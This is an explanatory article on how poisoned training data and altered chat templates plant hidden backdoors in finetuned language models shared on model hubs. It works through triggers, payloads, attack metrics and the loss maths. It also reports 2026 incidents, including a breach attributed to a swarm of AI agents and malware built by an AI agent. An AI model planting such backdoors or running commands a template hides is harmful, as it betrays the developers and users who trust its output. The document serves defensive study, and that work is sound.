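# Data poisoning of finetuned models: hidden behaviours that model cards do not disclose

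## Finetuning, backdoors and model cards

In data poisoning, an attacker slips examples into a machine-learning model's training data to teach it a behaviour that its trainer does not want. If the behaviour appears only in response to a particular cue, it is a backdoor. People who build on language models mostly encounter the problem when they download a model that somebody else has finetuned (trained further on a smaller dataset to change its skills or behaviour). They rarely see its training data.

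A hypothetical company that runs a booking service wants an assistant for its programmers. It does not want to send its source code to an outside firm, so an engineer looks for a model that the company can run on its own machines. She finds one that a small group has finetuned for writing web software. Its model card names the base model, describes the training set as 60,000 coding exercises from public sources, states a licence and reports scores on two coding benchmarks. She reruns the benchmarks and gets the same scores. But an attacker had contributed a few hundred of the exercises, which taught the model to leave out a security check whenever a request mentions a certain payment library. On other requests it writes sound code. The model card is accurate, but it does not mention this behaviour because the group that published the model does not know about it.

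The model the engineer downloaded is mostly numbers. A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses the weights to produce output, as Microsoft explains in a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors. Training adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples to make the desired text more probable. Pretraining does this with an enormous body of text, and finetuning with a far smaller one. The finished file does not record which examples changed which numbers. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if its developer does not publish the training data.

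Finetuning does not have to change all of a model's weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices in each layer. The method adds the product of two thin matrices, B (n by r) and A (r by m), to an n-by-m weight matrix W, with r much smaller than n or m. If n and m are both 4,096 and r is 8, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the paper reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full finetuning and a third of the memory use.

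Such a set of added weights is called an adapter, and its maker can share it without the base model. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of trained LoRA modules are publicly available on sites such as Hugging Face. Although adapters are small, they can contain backdoors. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to plant backdoors in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, then tested a method for removing them.

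Hugging Face is the best-known model hub, a public site where people upload and download models, adapters and datasets. The page that the engineer read there is a model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that a trained model be accompanied by a card of one or two pages. They were concerned about commercial face-analysis systems whose errors fell mostly on some groups of people and came to light only after the systems were in use. The researcher Joy Buolamwini, for example, had found that such systems failed to detect her face. The core of the proposed card was therefore test results broken down by group, for instance by age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these.

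The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that full detail about the training data may be impossible in practice, since the data may be proprietary. They meant the card to help well-meaning developers tell users where a model works and where it works less well, not to serve as a security check, and they wrote that its accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in. In the booking company's case, even an honest card would omit the hidden behaviour, because the group does not know about it.

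### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the resulting behaviour is called the payload. In the company's model, the trigger is a mention of the payment library and the payload is code without the security check.

Iwahana and colleagues define a backdoor in symbols. Let x be a prompt, t a trigger, and g(x, t) the same prompt after the attacker has applied the trigger. A backdoored model gives its normal response to x and the attacker's chosen response, y*, to g(x, t). The function g allows for triggers that aren't inserted strings. A trigger can be a rare word or a run of random letters, but Iwahana and colleagues also tested prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and prompts with a particular sentence structure. A topic or a date can also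 be a trigger. Someone who searches a dataset only for odd-looking strings will miss triggers such as a Shakespearean style.

Payloads vary just as much. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained some models to produce gibberish after the trigger, others to switch from English to German, and others to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Backdoored models are also called sleeper agents, after an Anthropic study in which planted backdoors persisted through safety training.

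### Neighbouring problems

Bad data can also make a model worse in general, which is much easier to notice. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) contrasted backdoors with an earlier experiment in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data got a model to misclassify one class of inputs 99% of the time. Any test on held-back data would expose such a model, so nobody would be likely to use it, whereas a backdoored model passes the same test. Damage to a model's refusals can be just as visible. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites work in which ten adversarial finetuning examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo. A tester needs only some harmful requests to find out that a model has lost its refusals altogether, but also needs the trigger if the model loses them only when the trigger is present.

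A jailbreak usually means a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user writes it at the time of use, and the model may have been trained without any tampering. A backdoor, by contrast, is planted before the model reaches the hub, and the person who later types the trigger may well be the victim, such as a programmer at the booking company who needs to take payments. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, accordingly lists backdoor poisoning and prompt injection (an attack through the text that a finished model receives) as separate entries. Jailbreaks and backdoors overlap in the jailbreak backdoor, where somebody has altered the weights in advance so that the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.

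Confusing a backdoor with malware has the most practical consequences. A model file can carry an ordinary malicious program. Some models come in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when loaded, and the 2026 survey cites the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face as a demonstration of the risk. Models may also come with their own program code, separate from the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a malicious model author who hides logic in that code to steal secrets from the private data a customer uses to finetune the model. The title uses "backdoor" in the older software sense of hidden instructions in a program, which a reviewer could in principle read.

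A learned backdoor consists of slightly different numbers in the model's weights and contains no such instructions. The SafeTensors format protects against code hidden in the model file but, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* points out, not against malicious behaviour by the model itself. If the booking company had run a malware scanner on its download, the scanner would have found nothing, because the file contained no malicious code.

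### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know its trigger, so they can measure how well it works. Three figures are in common use. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as it should. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs that contain a similar but wrong trigger. Suppose that an investigator has learned what sets off the booking company's model and tries it on 100 prompts of each kind, with these invented results:

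| Prompts | What the investigator counts | Count out of 100 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the payment library | Code without the security check | 96 | Attack success rate: 96% |
| Make ordinary coding requests | Sound code | 98 | Clean accuracy: 98% |
| Mention a library with a similar name | Sound code | 89 | Near-trigger accuracy: 89% |

The two failures among the ordinary requests are probably mistakes that any coding model would make. The eleven failures on the similar name are too many to explain that way, and suggest that the wrong library sometimes triggers the backdoor. All three figures are high, which is what the attacker wants. High clean accuracy would look good on a model card, but here it helps hide the backdoor.

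An attack success rate means little without a baseline. If an unpoisoned model of the same kind omitted the security check in 30 of the 100 payment requests, the backdoor would account for only part of the 96. The rate also depends on how researchers count successes. In their tests of harmful requests, Iwahana and colleagues counted a success whenever a keyword search found no refusal in the answer, so a rambling, useless reply would also count. Souly and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the answer complied.

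Clean accuracy can mean narrowly that a model does not show the backdoor behaviour without the trigger, or broadly that it still performs well on ordinary tasks. In their language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues measured it as the share of outputs for prompts without the trigger that did not switch language. A model that wrote nonsense in English would have scored perfectly, so they also ran standard benchmarks on their finetuned models. The models with the backdoor did about as well as those without it.

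Near-trigger accuracy is the least settled of the three, because it depends on which near misses the tester picks. Souly and colleagues found that their finetuned models stayed accurate when given a similar-looking but distinct trigger. Microsoft found that some of the real trigger's tokens (word fragments) were often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough. These results need not conflict, because the tests used different kinds of near miss. But a published near-trigger accuracy of 99% does not show that only the exact phrase will activate the backdoor.

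The booking company could have measured only one of the three, clean accuracy, because it cannot write the prompts for the first and third rows of the table without knowing the trigger. Its engineer checked roughly this when she reran the benchmarks. If the payment library came up in one request in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 requests would have about a one in ten chance of including it, and a single bad answer among 1,000 would look like an ordinary mistake.

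### History

Research on backdoors in neural networks began several years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the early experiments used models that are now small or obsolete. In 2017, Gu and colleagues altered a street-sign detector so that it classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unaltered detector. They also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository with 39 models, and called the process by which users find, download and retrain such models the "model supply chain". *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) extended the attack to pretrained language models, with a backdoor that remained after the victim had finetuned the weights on clean data. An unpoisoned model classified 4.2% of negative film-review sentences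 containing the trigger words as positive. The attacks designed for the paper raised this to at least 99.8%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed within a point of the unpoisoned model's. Kurita and colleagues suggested that an attacker could spread such weights by posing as a mirror of a standard model or by offering a specialised one. Each of their models did only one classification task. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined models finetuned to follow written instructions for many tasks. Wan and colleagues placed at most 400 poisoned examples in five of ten training datasets, so that the model would treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. On thirteen tasks that were not in the training data, models of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters classified nearly all the negative texts that mentioned him as positive,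 with no loss of accuracy on regular inputs.

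## The supply chain of a finetuned model and where it can be attacked

Wan and colleagues planted their backdoor through the training data, while Kurita and colleagues planted theirs in pretrained weights that the victim then finetuned. Several other people may also have handled a model on a hub. Suppose the group behind the booking company's model started from a large laboratory's base model, trained a LoRA adapter on exercises contributed by volunteers, and merged the adapter into the base weights so that users could download everything at once. An engineer at another company wants the same model, but it is too large for her laptop, so she downloads a smaller copy made by a hobbyist.

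The hobbyist is a quantiser, someone who stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, though this makes the weights less precise. Other people merge models, usually by averaging the weights of several finetuned versions of one base model without further training. Others simply re-upload a model from a new account. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) that the big developers typically release only full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantised files that people actually run. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the dominant format for quantised models, across about 180,000 repositories. Besides weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text format the model expects.

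| Who | What an attacker here could change | What the attacker needs to know | What the next party can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model publisher | All the weights and all the files published with them | Roughly how people will finetune the model | The publisher's identity and the model's test scores |
| Dataset contributor | Some of the training examples | Which datasets finetuners use | The examples themselves |
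| Finetuner | The weights, the training data and the model card | What sort of model people are looking for | The model's behaviour, and the data if the finetuner publishes them |
| Adapter author | The added weights | Which base model the adapter has to fit | The model's answers with and without the adapter |
| Merger | The choice of models and the combined weights | Which models people like to combine | The source models, if the merger lists them |
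| Quantiser | The rounded weights, the chat template and other settings | Which popular models lack a small version | The template, against the original publisher's |
| Re-uploader | Any file in the copied repository | Which names people search for | The account name, and each file against the original |
| Hub, or an intruder there | Any file, download count or search ranking | A password or a flaw in the hub's software | Files against a fingerprint that the publisher posted elsewhere |
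| Deployer | The template, the standing instructions and the software that runs the model | Who will use the product | Only the answers |

A re-uploaded model is easiest to check when it should be an exact copy of the original, because anyone can compare the two files' hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if a single byte changes. Comparing hashes can't reveal tampering after finetuning, merging or quantisation, because these processes change the weights anyway. Someone who downloads a quantised model can still compare its chat template with the one the original developer published, but to check the weights they would have to quantise the original themselves, which would make the download unnecessary.

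Someone who quantises a model in good faith can still bring out a hidden behaviour. Rounding changes every weight slightly, which lets an attacker train a model that looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. Experiments on three popular language models showed that this works for GGUF. Tests on the original model would miss the problem, so whoever deploys a quantised model has to test the quantised version.

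An intruder at the hub could do the most damage, because they could swap files under a trusted publisher's name. In July 2026 an attacker got into Hugging Face. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the hub's dataset-processing software and run code on the hub. The attacker, which OpenAI later identified as probably a swarm of its own AI agents, reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the company's own account is right, the models on the site were unaffected. The incident still shows that a dataset can be used to attack the computer that processes it, as well as the model trained on it.

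### Three threat cases

In the booking company's case, everyone who published a model was honest. The attacker only contributed exercises to a dataset, and did not choose the base model, the number of training steps or the other examples. He needed to know, or guess, that somebody would train on the dataset. The group that did the finetuning was in the best position to catch him, because it had a copy of the poisoned exercises.

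How often such an attacker would succeed is debatable. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) considers it unrealistic to poison a victim's own finetuning data, because developers curate these datasets well and are likely to remove mislabelled examples. That is plausible for classification, where a label can be plainly wrong. But coding exercises have no such labels, and a solution that runs correctly but leaves out one security check would look fine to most reviewers, particularly among 60,000 others.

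A malicious publisher of finetuned weights picks the training data herself, so she does not have to get poisoned examples past a curator. She also picks the training settings, measures the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, and retrains until she is satisfied with both. She then writes the model card. She still has to get people to download the model, so she needs a good benchmark score, a familiar name or a popular niche. Anyone who downloads it gets the weights and her description of them, but cannot inspect the training data unless she publishes it, and she can publish a version with the poisoned examples removed.

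The remaining case is an honest finetuner who starts from a backdoored base model. The attacker has no control over the model after releasing it, and the victim continues training on clean data. If the booking company's group were in this position, it could read all 60,000 exercises and find nothing wrong. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker starts with somebody else's clean model, because pretraining a large one from scratch would cost too much, and does not change its architecture, because people are more likely to notice changes to code. The attack needs less access than poisoning the victim's data, and many models may be finetuned from one base model, but the backdoor has to survive the finetuner's training.

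The person who downloads the model cannot tell from the weights which of these cases applies, but the cases differ in who could have found the backdoor. A careful finetuner might find poisoned exercises by auditing the data, but that audit will not find a backdoor that came with the base model. If the publisher is malicious, the user is the first person with a reason to look for the backdoor.

### What the attacker may want

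The choice of trigger depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who will type the trigger himself, for instance to make a deployed chatbot comply with harmful requests, can choose a random string that nobody else will enter. If he wants other people to set off the backdoor, he needs a phrase or topic that comes up in ordinary work, as the payment library does. A common trigger makes the backdoor more useful but also more likely to be noticed.

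Many attackers want the model to produce bad output that the victim trusts, such as insecure code, a slanted opinion, a wrong answer that sounds right, or a link to the attacker's website. If the model runs as an agent that can use other software, the attacker may also want it to take actions. An attacker may instead want to steal the data that a later user finetunes the model on.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, built base models that let their provider steal a customer's finetuning data. A finetuning dataset usually consists of queries and the desired replies. The queries are the part worth stealing, because a thief who has them can get good replies from any strong model. Before releasing the base model, the provider trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating, word for word, a query from its training data that begins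 with a given word, or to decline if it has seen no such query. A customer then finetunes the model on private data and offers it to the public. The model still follows the instruction but now repeats the customer's queries, so the provider can collect them by sending it messages like any other user.

The thief has to guess how the queries begin, but that is not hard. Zhang and colleagues counted only 797 different opening words in 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset. He also has to know which products descend from his base model. Developers often announce this, and an honest model card that names the base model would help him.

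Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, with 5,000 finetuning examples at a time. They recovered up to 76.3% of the queries in full in the realistic setting, where the attacker knew nothing about the private data, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew the opening words. Ordinary models also leak, but the backdoor increased the leakage. For the largest Qwen model on one of the datasets, the average match between its output and real queries was 18.7% without the backdoor and 49.2% with it. The model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, was 79.6 before the backdoor was added and 79.9 after, so the benchmark would not have revealed it.

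The attack depends on training the model to predict the queries as well as the replies. Zhang and colleagues found that several common finetuning packages, including Hugging Face's TRL, did this by default. A finetuner who trains on the replies alone should therefore be much less exposed. The paper reports that three other defences failed to stop the attack without making the model noticeably worse: longer finetuning, looking for models that are suspiciously good at repeating training data, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can memorise.

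Wen and colleagues had a more modest goal, membership inference. The attacker already has a record, such as somebody's name, address and phone number, and wants to know whether the victim trained on it. For language models, the attacker first makes the base model memorise a set of such records. Finetuning reinforces the model's memory of those in the victim's data, while the model gradually forgets the others. The attacker then compares how well the finetuned model predicts each record.

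In a test with personal details from a public privacy dataset, this raised the share of finetuning records that the attacker correctly identified from 4.9% to 87.4%, while he wrongly flagged 1% of the records that were not in the data. The model's general ability to predict text did not change. But the experiment used a model of 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and repeated each record ten times in the finetuning data. The attacker also needed the model's output probabilities, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker needed only its text. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore more worrying for a company that finetunes a downloaded model today.

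### Attacks on the files around the weights

Apart from the break-in at Hugging Face, all the attacks described so far in this section work through the weights. A downloaded model also comes with files that a computer uses to load and run it, and these can do harm without any training. The simplest attack is to put ordinary malware in a pickle file or in the model's loading code. This works regardless of the model's quality.

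The chat template is a less obvious target. Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can take a legitimate GGUF file, change only the template and publish the result. In symbols, let *m* be a conversation, *T*(*m*) the text that the original template makes of it, and *p* a hidden instruction. The altered template *T′* works like this:

- *T′*(*m*) = *p* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase;
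- *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), if it does not.

The template places *p* ahead of the deployer's standing instructions, in the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative. The user never sees *p*, and a filter that screens user input cannot catch it because the template adds it separately. In tests on eighteen models from seven families, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and the models gave out the attacker's web addresses more than 80% of the time. Fogel and colleagues measured no loss of quality on prompts without the trigger. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files.

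Fogel and colleagues call this a backdoor, and it looks just like one from the outside, but the model is following an instruction in the template, not a behaviour it learned. A model that follows instructions well will follow this one well. Loading the same weights with the original template gives a clean model, whereas a learned backdoor would remain after the template was replaced.

Hiding an instruction in a template is a different attack from using a template to run malicious code. JFrog, a software security company, describes a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running models, that let a template execute Python commands on the user's machine. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw, but templates can still add hidden instructions because they are designed to add text to prompts.

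Templates are readable text, so a reviewer is much more likely to find a backdoor in a template than in weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can spot the added condition, but that people do not treat templates as code that needs a security review. Two of the researchers behind the attack work for Pillar, but their paper suggests that the condition is easier to miss. It takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that may run to hundreds, and resembles the legitimate conditions around it. The reviewer also has to read the template in the downloaded file. Pillar's original disclosure, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, warned that a repository can display a clean template online while the file that people download contains a different one.

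A hub could do this checking for everyone. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct chat templates among Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files. A small team could read them all, and software could then hold back any template that didn't match an approved one.

### Malicious uploads in 2026

Attackers have used several of these methods. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. Within weeks an account named Open-OSS had published a repository under the model's name. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the model card copied OpenAI's nearly word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, but it told users to run a script after downloading. The script printed fake training output, then fetched commands from a public website and, on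 Windows, installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending models list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes that the attacker faked most of these downloads and likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download figure is therefore a very poor measure of the number of victims. Users also learn little about a model from its popularity or a well-written card. HiddenLayer found six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious script. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled access to the fake Privacy Filter.

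In November, the security research group malspark carried out the widest search, scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and examining 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026). One account had created fourteen repositories on 22 November, twelve of them empty and named after models that people were expecting. The other two repositories contained "uncensored" models with a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models does not read.

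The templates of those two models were clean at first. On 26 November the attacker replaced them, and from then on each model began every reply with a line of commands. Pasting that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, would extract the program and start it. Reading the template on 25 November would not have protected someone who then accepted an update. A check covers only the version checked, so deployers need to pin the exact version they use and check again before changing it.

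The other account offered three identical copies of a small Qwen model. Whenever the user's message contained the words "What is", the template instructed any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it. malspark could not recover the script. In both campaigns, loading the model and chatting with it did no damage by itself. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed them all two days later. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded them ran the commands.

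JFrog reported a fake Llama model whose files contained a password stealer instead of a language model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) lists three ways the malware tried to run: custom loading code, two pickle files and a chat template designed to break out of its restrictions. Current versions of the usual software block the pickle files and the template by default. The custom code runs only if the user has turned on a setting to trust code from the repository, which some genuine models require.

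An AI agent had built the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the stealer on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded another model, without weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all thirteen of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Scanners had missed cruder attacks. In March 2026 a supposed Qwen2 model turned out to be a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, far too small to contain a language model, that gave the attacker remote control of any computer that opened it. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), it had been up for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the site had either passed it or not yet scanned it. The two models in the earlier nullifAI case apparently went unnoticed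 for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

All of these uploads relied on code or a chat template, and none of the reports describes a malicious backdoor that a model learned in training. The hubs may still host such backdoors, because malspark's scan covered templates and data attached to the ends of files and could not have detected a learned backdoor in any of the 3.27 million repositories. The scan may also have missed some malicious templates. *Canary*, a web page with no date or author, claims 24 among 185,000 GGUF models, though that figure needs confirmation.

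Attackers may also have had little reason to tamper with weights so far. A password stealer gets results within minutes of a download, whereas a learned backdoor takes training and testing, and works only if somebody deploys the model, the trigger comes up and the victim acts on the output. But the known cases are a poor guide to how common each type of attack is, because the victim of a password stealer has a good chance of finding out, while the booking company might never connect a theft from its payment page with a model it downloaded a year earlier.

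The best-known upload with tampered weights was a demonstration by the company Mithril Security. In 2023 it edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to give a false answer about the first person on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI's, and publicly explained what it had done. The demonstration showed that a hub would host such a model and that the model could otherwise seem normal, but it is not evidence that criminals have done the same.

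## How poisoned examples install a hidden behaviour

An attacker who contributes poisoned examples to a dataset relies on the victim's own finetuning to change the model's weights, whereas Mithril Security changed PoisonGPT's weights directly.

Finetuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers in the training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, give the standard loss, which for one example with prompt x and answer y is:

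ℓ(x, y; θ) = −Σₛ log P(yₛ | x, y₁ … yₛ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and yₛ is token number s of the answer. The formula adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1% adds about 6.9.

For a dataset of n clean and k poisoned examples, the total is:

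L(θ) = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ ℓ(g(xⱼ, t), yⱼ*; θ)

The sum over i covers the clean examples and their intended answers. The sum over j covers the attacker's examples, where g(xⱼ, t) is a prompt with the trigger t applied and yⱼ* is the payload. L does not distinguish the attacker's terms from the clean ones, so training reduces both.

### Why the behaviour becomes conditional

In one finetuning experiment, Souly and colleagues used a harmless payload, a switch from English to German. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on English questions and answers, some of which they poisoned by adding the trigger to the end of the question and replacing the answer with a German translation. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the translations so that the German would be typical of the model's own output. For instance, a poisoned example might consist of the question "Why do cats purr?", the trigger, and an answer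 in German.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, which contain a trigger and are answered in German. A model that ignores the trigger minimises its loss from the choice of language by answering in German 4.8% of the time, the share of German answers in the data. That loss totals 201. For a model that uses the trigger and picks the right language 99% of the time, whether or not the trigger is present, the total is about 11. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards using the trigger.

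The clean examples are essential to hiding the backdoor. If the dataset held only the 50 poisoned examples, the model could fit them by answering everything in German, which anyone would notice. Training on the clean examples penalises German answers to ordinary questions, so the model learns to answer in German only when the prompt contains the trigger.

In their jailbreak experiments, Souly and colleagues matched every harmful request that had the trigger and a compliant answer with one that had no trigger and a refusal. A finetuner who adds refusals to make a model safer may therefore supply one of the two kinds of example that an attacker needs.

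Most of the loss in the German example falls on the first word or two of the answer. Once an answer has begun in German, an ordinary model will continue in German, so the later tokens are easy to predict. In the booking company's model, the important token comes later, where sound code would begin the security check and the poisoned code skips it. The rest of a poisoned exercise can be good code.

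### A toy model

A model with two weights is enough to show why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a simulation of a language model. Let z be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The probability of a German answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wz))

The weight b sets how likely German is in general, and w sets how much the trigger adds. Before finetuning, b is −5 and w is 0, so the model answers in German 0.7% of the time with or without the trigger. Keep b fixed for now. After each example, training changes w by

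Δw = η(y − p)z

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and y is 1 for a German answer and 0 for an English one. In a clean example z is 0, so Δw is exactly 0. In a poisoned example z and y are both 1, so w rises by η(1 − p). With η at 0.5, this happens:

| Poisoned examples seen | w | German answers with the trigger | German answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
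| 5 | 2.4 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 38% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 5.7 | 67% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 6.4 | 80% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 7.1 | 89% | 0.7% |

The results are the same whether the dataset contains 1,000 clean examples or 100,000, because clean examples never change w. A larger dataset makes the poisoned share smaller, but it also makes training longer, so the model still trains on every poisoned example. The number of poisoned examples needed to reach 80% does depend on the learning rate, rising from 10 at a rate of 1 to 41 at a rate of 0.25.

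Each poisoned example also has less effect than the one before. The first adds 0.50 to w and the twentieth adds only 0.11, because by then the model already gives German a high probability and there is little error left to correct. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shrinking effect can work against an attacker. It analyses logistic regression and similar models where the trigger can be stronger in training than in use, as when an attacker trains on large stickers but can only put a small one on a real stop sign. Attack success rose with the training trigger's strength up to a point and then fell. The toy model behaves the same way. If the poisoned prompts had z = 10, a w of 0.64 would be enough for 80% success on them, but a user's trigger at z = 1 would then produce German only 1.3% of the time.

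Flynn and colleagues also found that a trigger works best along a direction in which the clean data hardly vary, because the clean examples then do little to counteract the poisoned ones. The toy model is the extreme case, since z is constant in the clean data.

### Where real networks differ

A real network has no weight that only the trigger uses. Even in the toy model, b affects every answer, and a finetuner would train it too. Training on English answers then lowers b from −5 to about −6.5 after 1,000 clean examples and to about −10.8 after 100,000. Dataset size therefore has a small effect. If the poisoned examples came at the end, the model would need about four more of them to reach 80% after 100,000 clean examples than after 1,000.

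Souly and colleagues found a similarly weak dependence on dataset size when they fitted formulas to their finetuning results. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. They caution against taking the exact form seriously, because other formulas might fit about as well.

Shared weights also let examples without the trigger weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues further finetuned models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell sharply. In the toy model with b fixed, such examples cannot change w.

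Clean examples that contain the trigger compete with the poisoned ones more directly. Suppose c clean examples happen to contain it and have English answers. Each of them lowers w by ηp, while each poisoned example raises w by η(1 − p). With enough training the two effects balance when k(1 − p) = cp, which gives:

p = k / (k + c)

If a trigger never occurs in the clean data, c is 0 and the attacker can get as close to 100% as the training allows. Suppose that 300 of the booking company's 60,000 exercises are poisoned. If one clean exercise in 10,000 mentions the payment library, there are about six competing examples, and the backdoor could reach 98%. If one in 100 mentions it, there are about 600, and the limit is 33%. A larger clean dataset therefore does protect the model against a common trigger, because c grows with n.

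Training software usually averages the adjustment over a batch of examples. In the toy model, it would make little difference whether four poisoned examples arrived in one batch or in four, but in a real model it can. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open-weight model, and varied the share of poisoned text in the affected batches from 10% to 50%. The model needed more poisoned text to learn the hidden behaviour when that share was higher. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they did not test this. One possible reason is that common training methods such as Adam rescale each step, so a batch with four times as much poison does not move the weights four times as far. The effect may matter little in practice, since a contributor's few examples will rarely land in the same batch.

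The learning rate matters less than the toy model predicts. Under that model, cutting the rate sixteenfold should require about sixteen times as many poisoned examples, but in the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo it raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

The toy model also starts with a feature, z, that detects the trigger perfectly, whereas a real network has to learn its own detector. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) studied how learning features affects an attack, using a single artificial neuron that they could solve exactly. Let π be the poisoned fraction of one class of the training data, and let α be the strength of the trigger, or how far it moves an input. If the neuron's features are fixed, a successful attack needs α in proportion to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron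 can adapt its features, the poisoned examples shift them towards the trigger, and α need only grow as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong.

In experiments on small image datasets, networks that learned their own features also needed a weaker trigger at every level of poisoning. Seddik and Seddik conclude that an audit based on linear models will underestimate the risk. They also prove that, for small π, poisoning reduces clean accuracy by at most the order of π², which is consistent with the normal benchmark scores of poisoned models. But words have no obvious equivalent of α, so the exponents do not transfer directly to language models.

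Both theory papers describe an attack by the fraction of the data that is poisoned, while the toy model uses the number of poisoned examples, because they assume different amounts of training. The papers describe a model trained until its average loss cannot fall any further, so the result depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean data. The toy table follows a single pass through the data, in which each poisoned example adjusts the model once. Finetuners often make only one or a few passes, so the count is usually the better guide for them.

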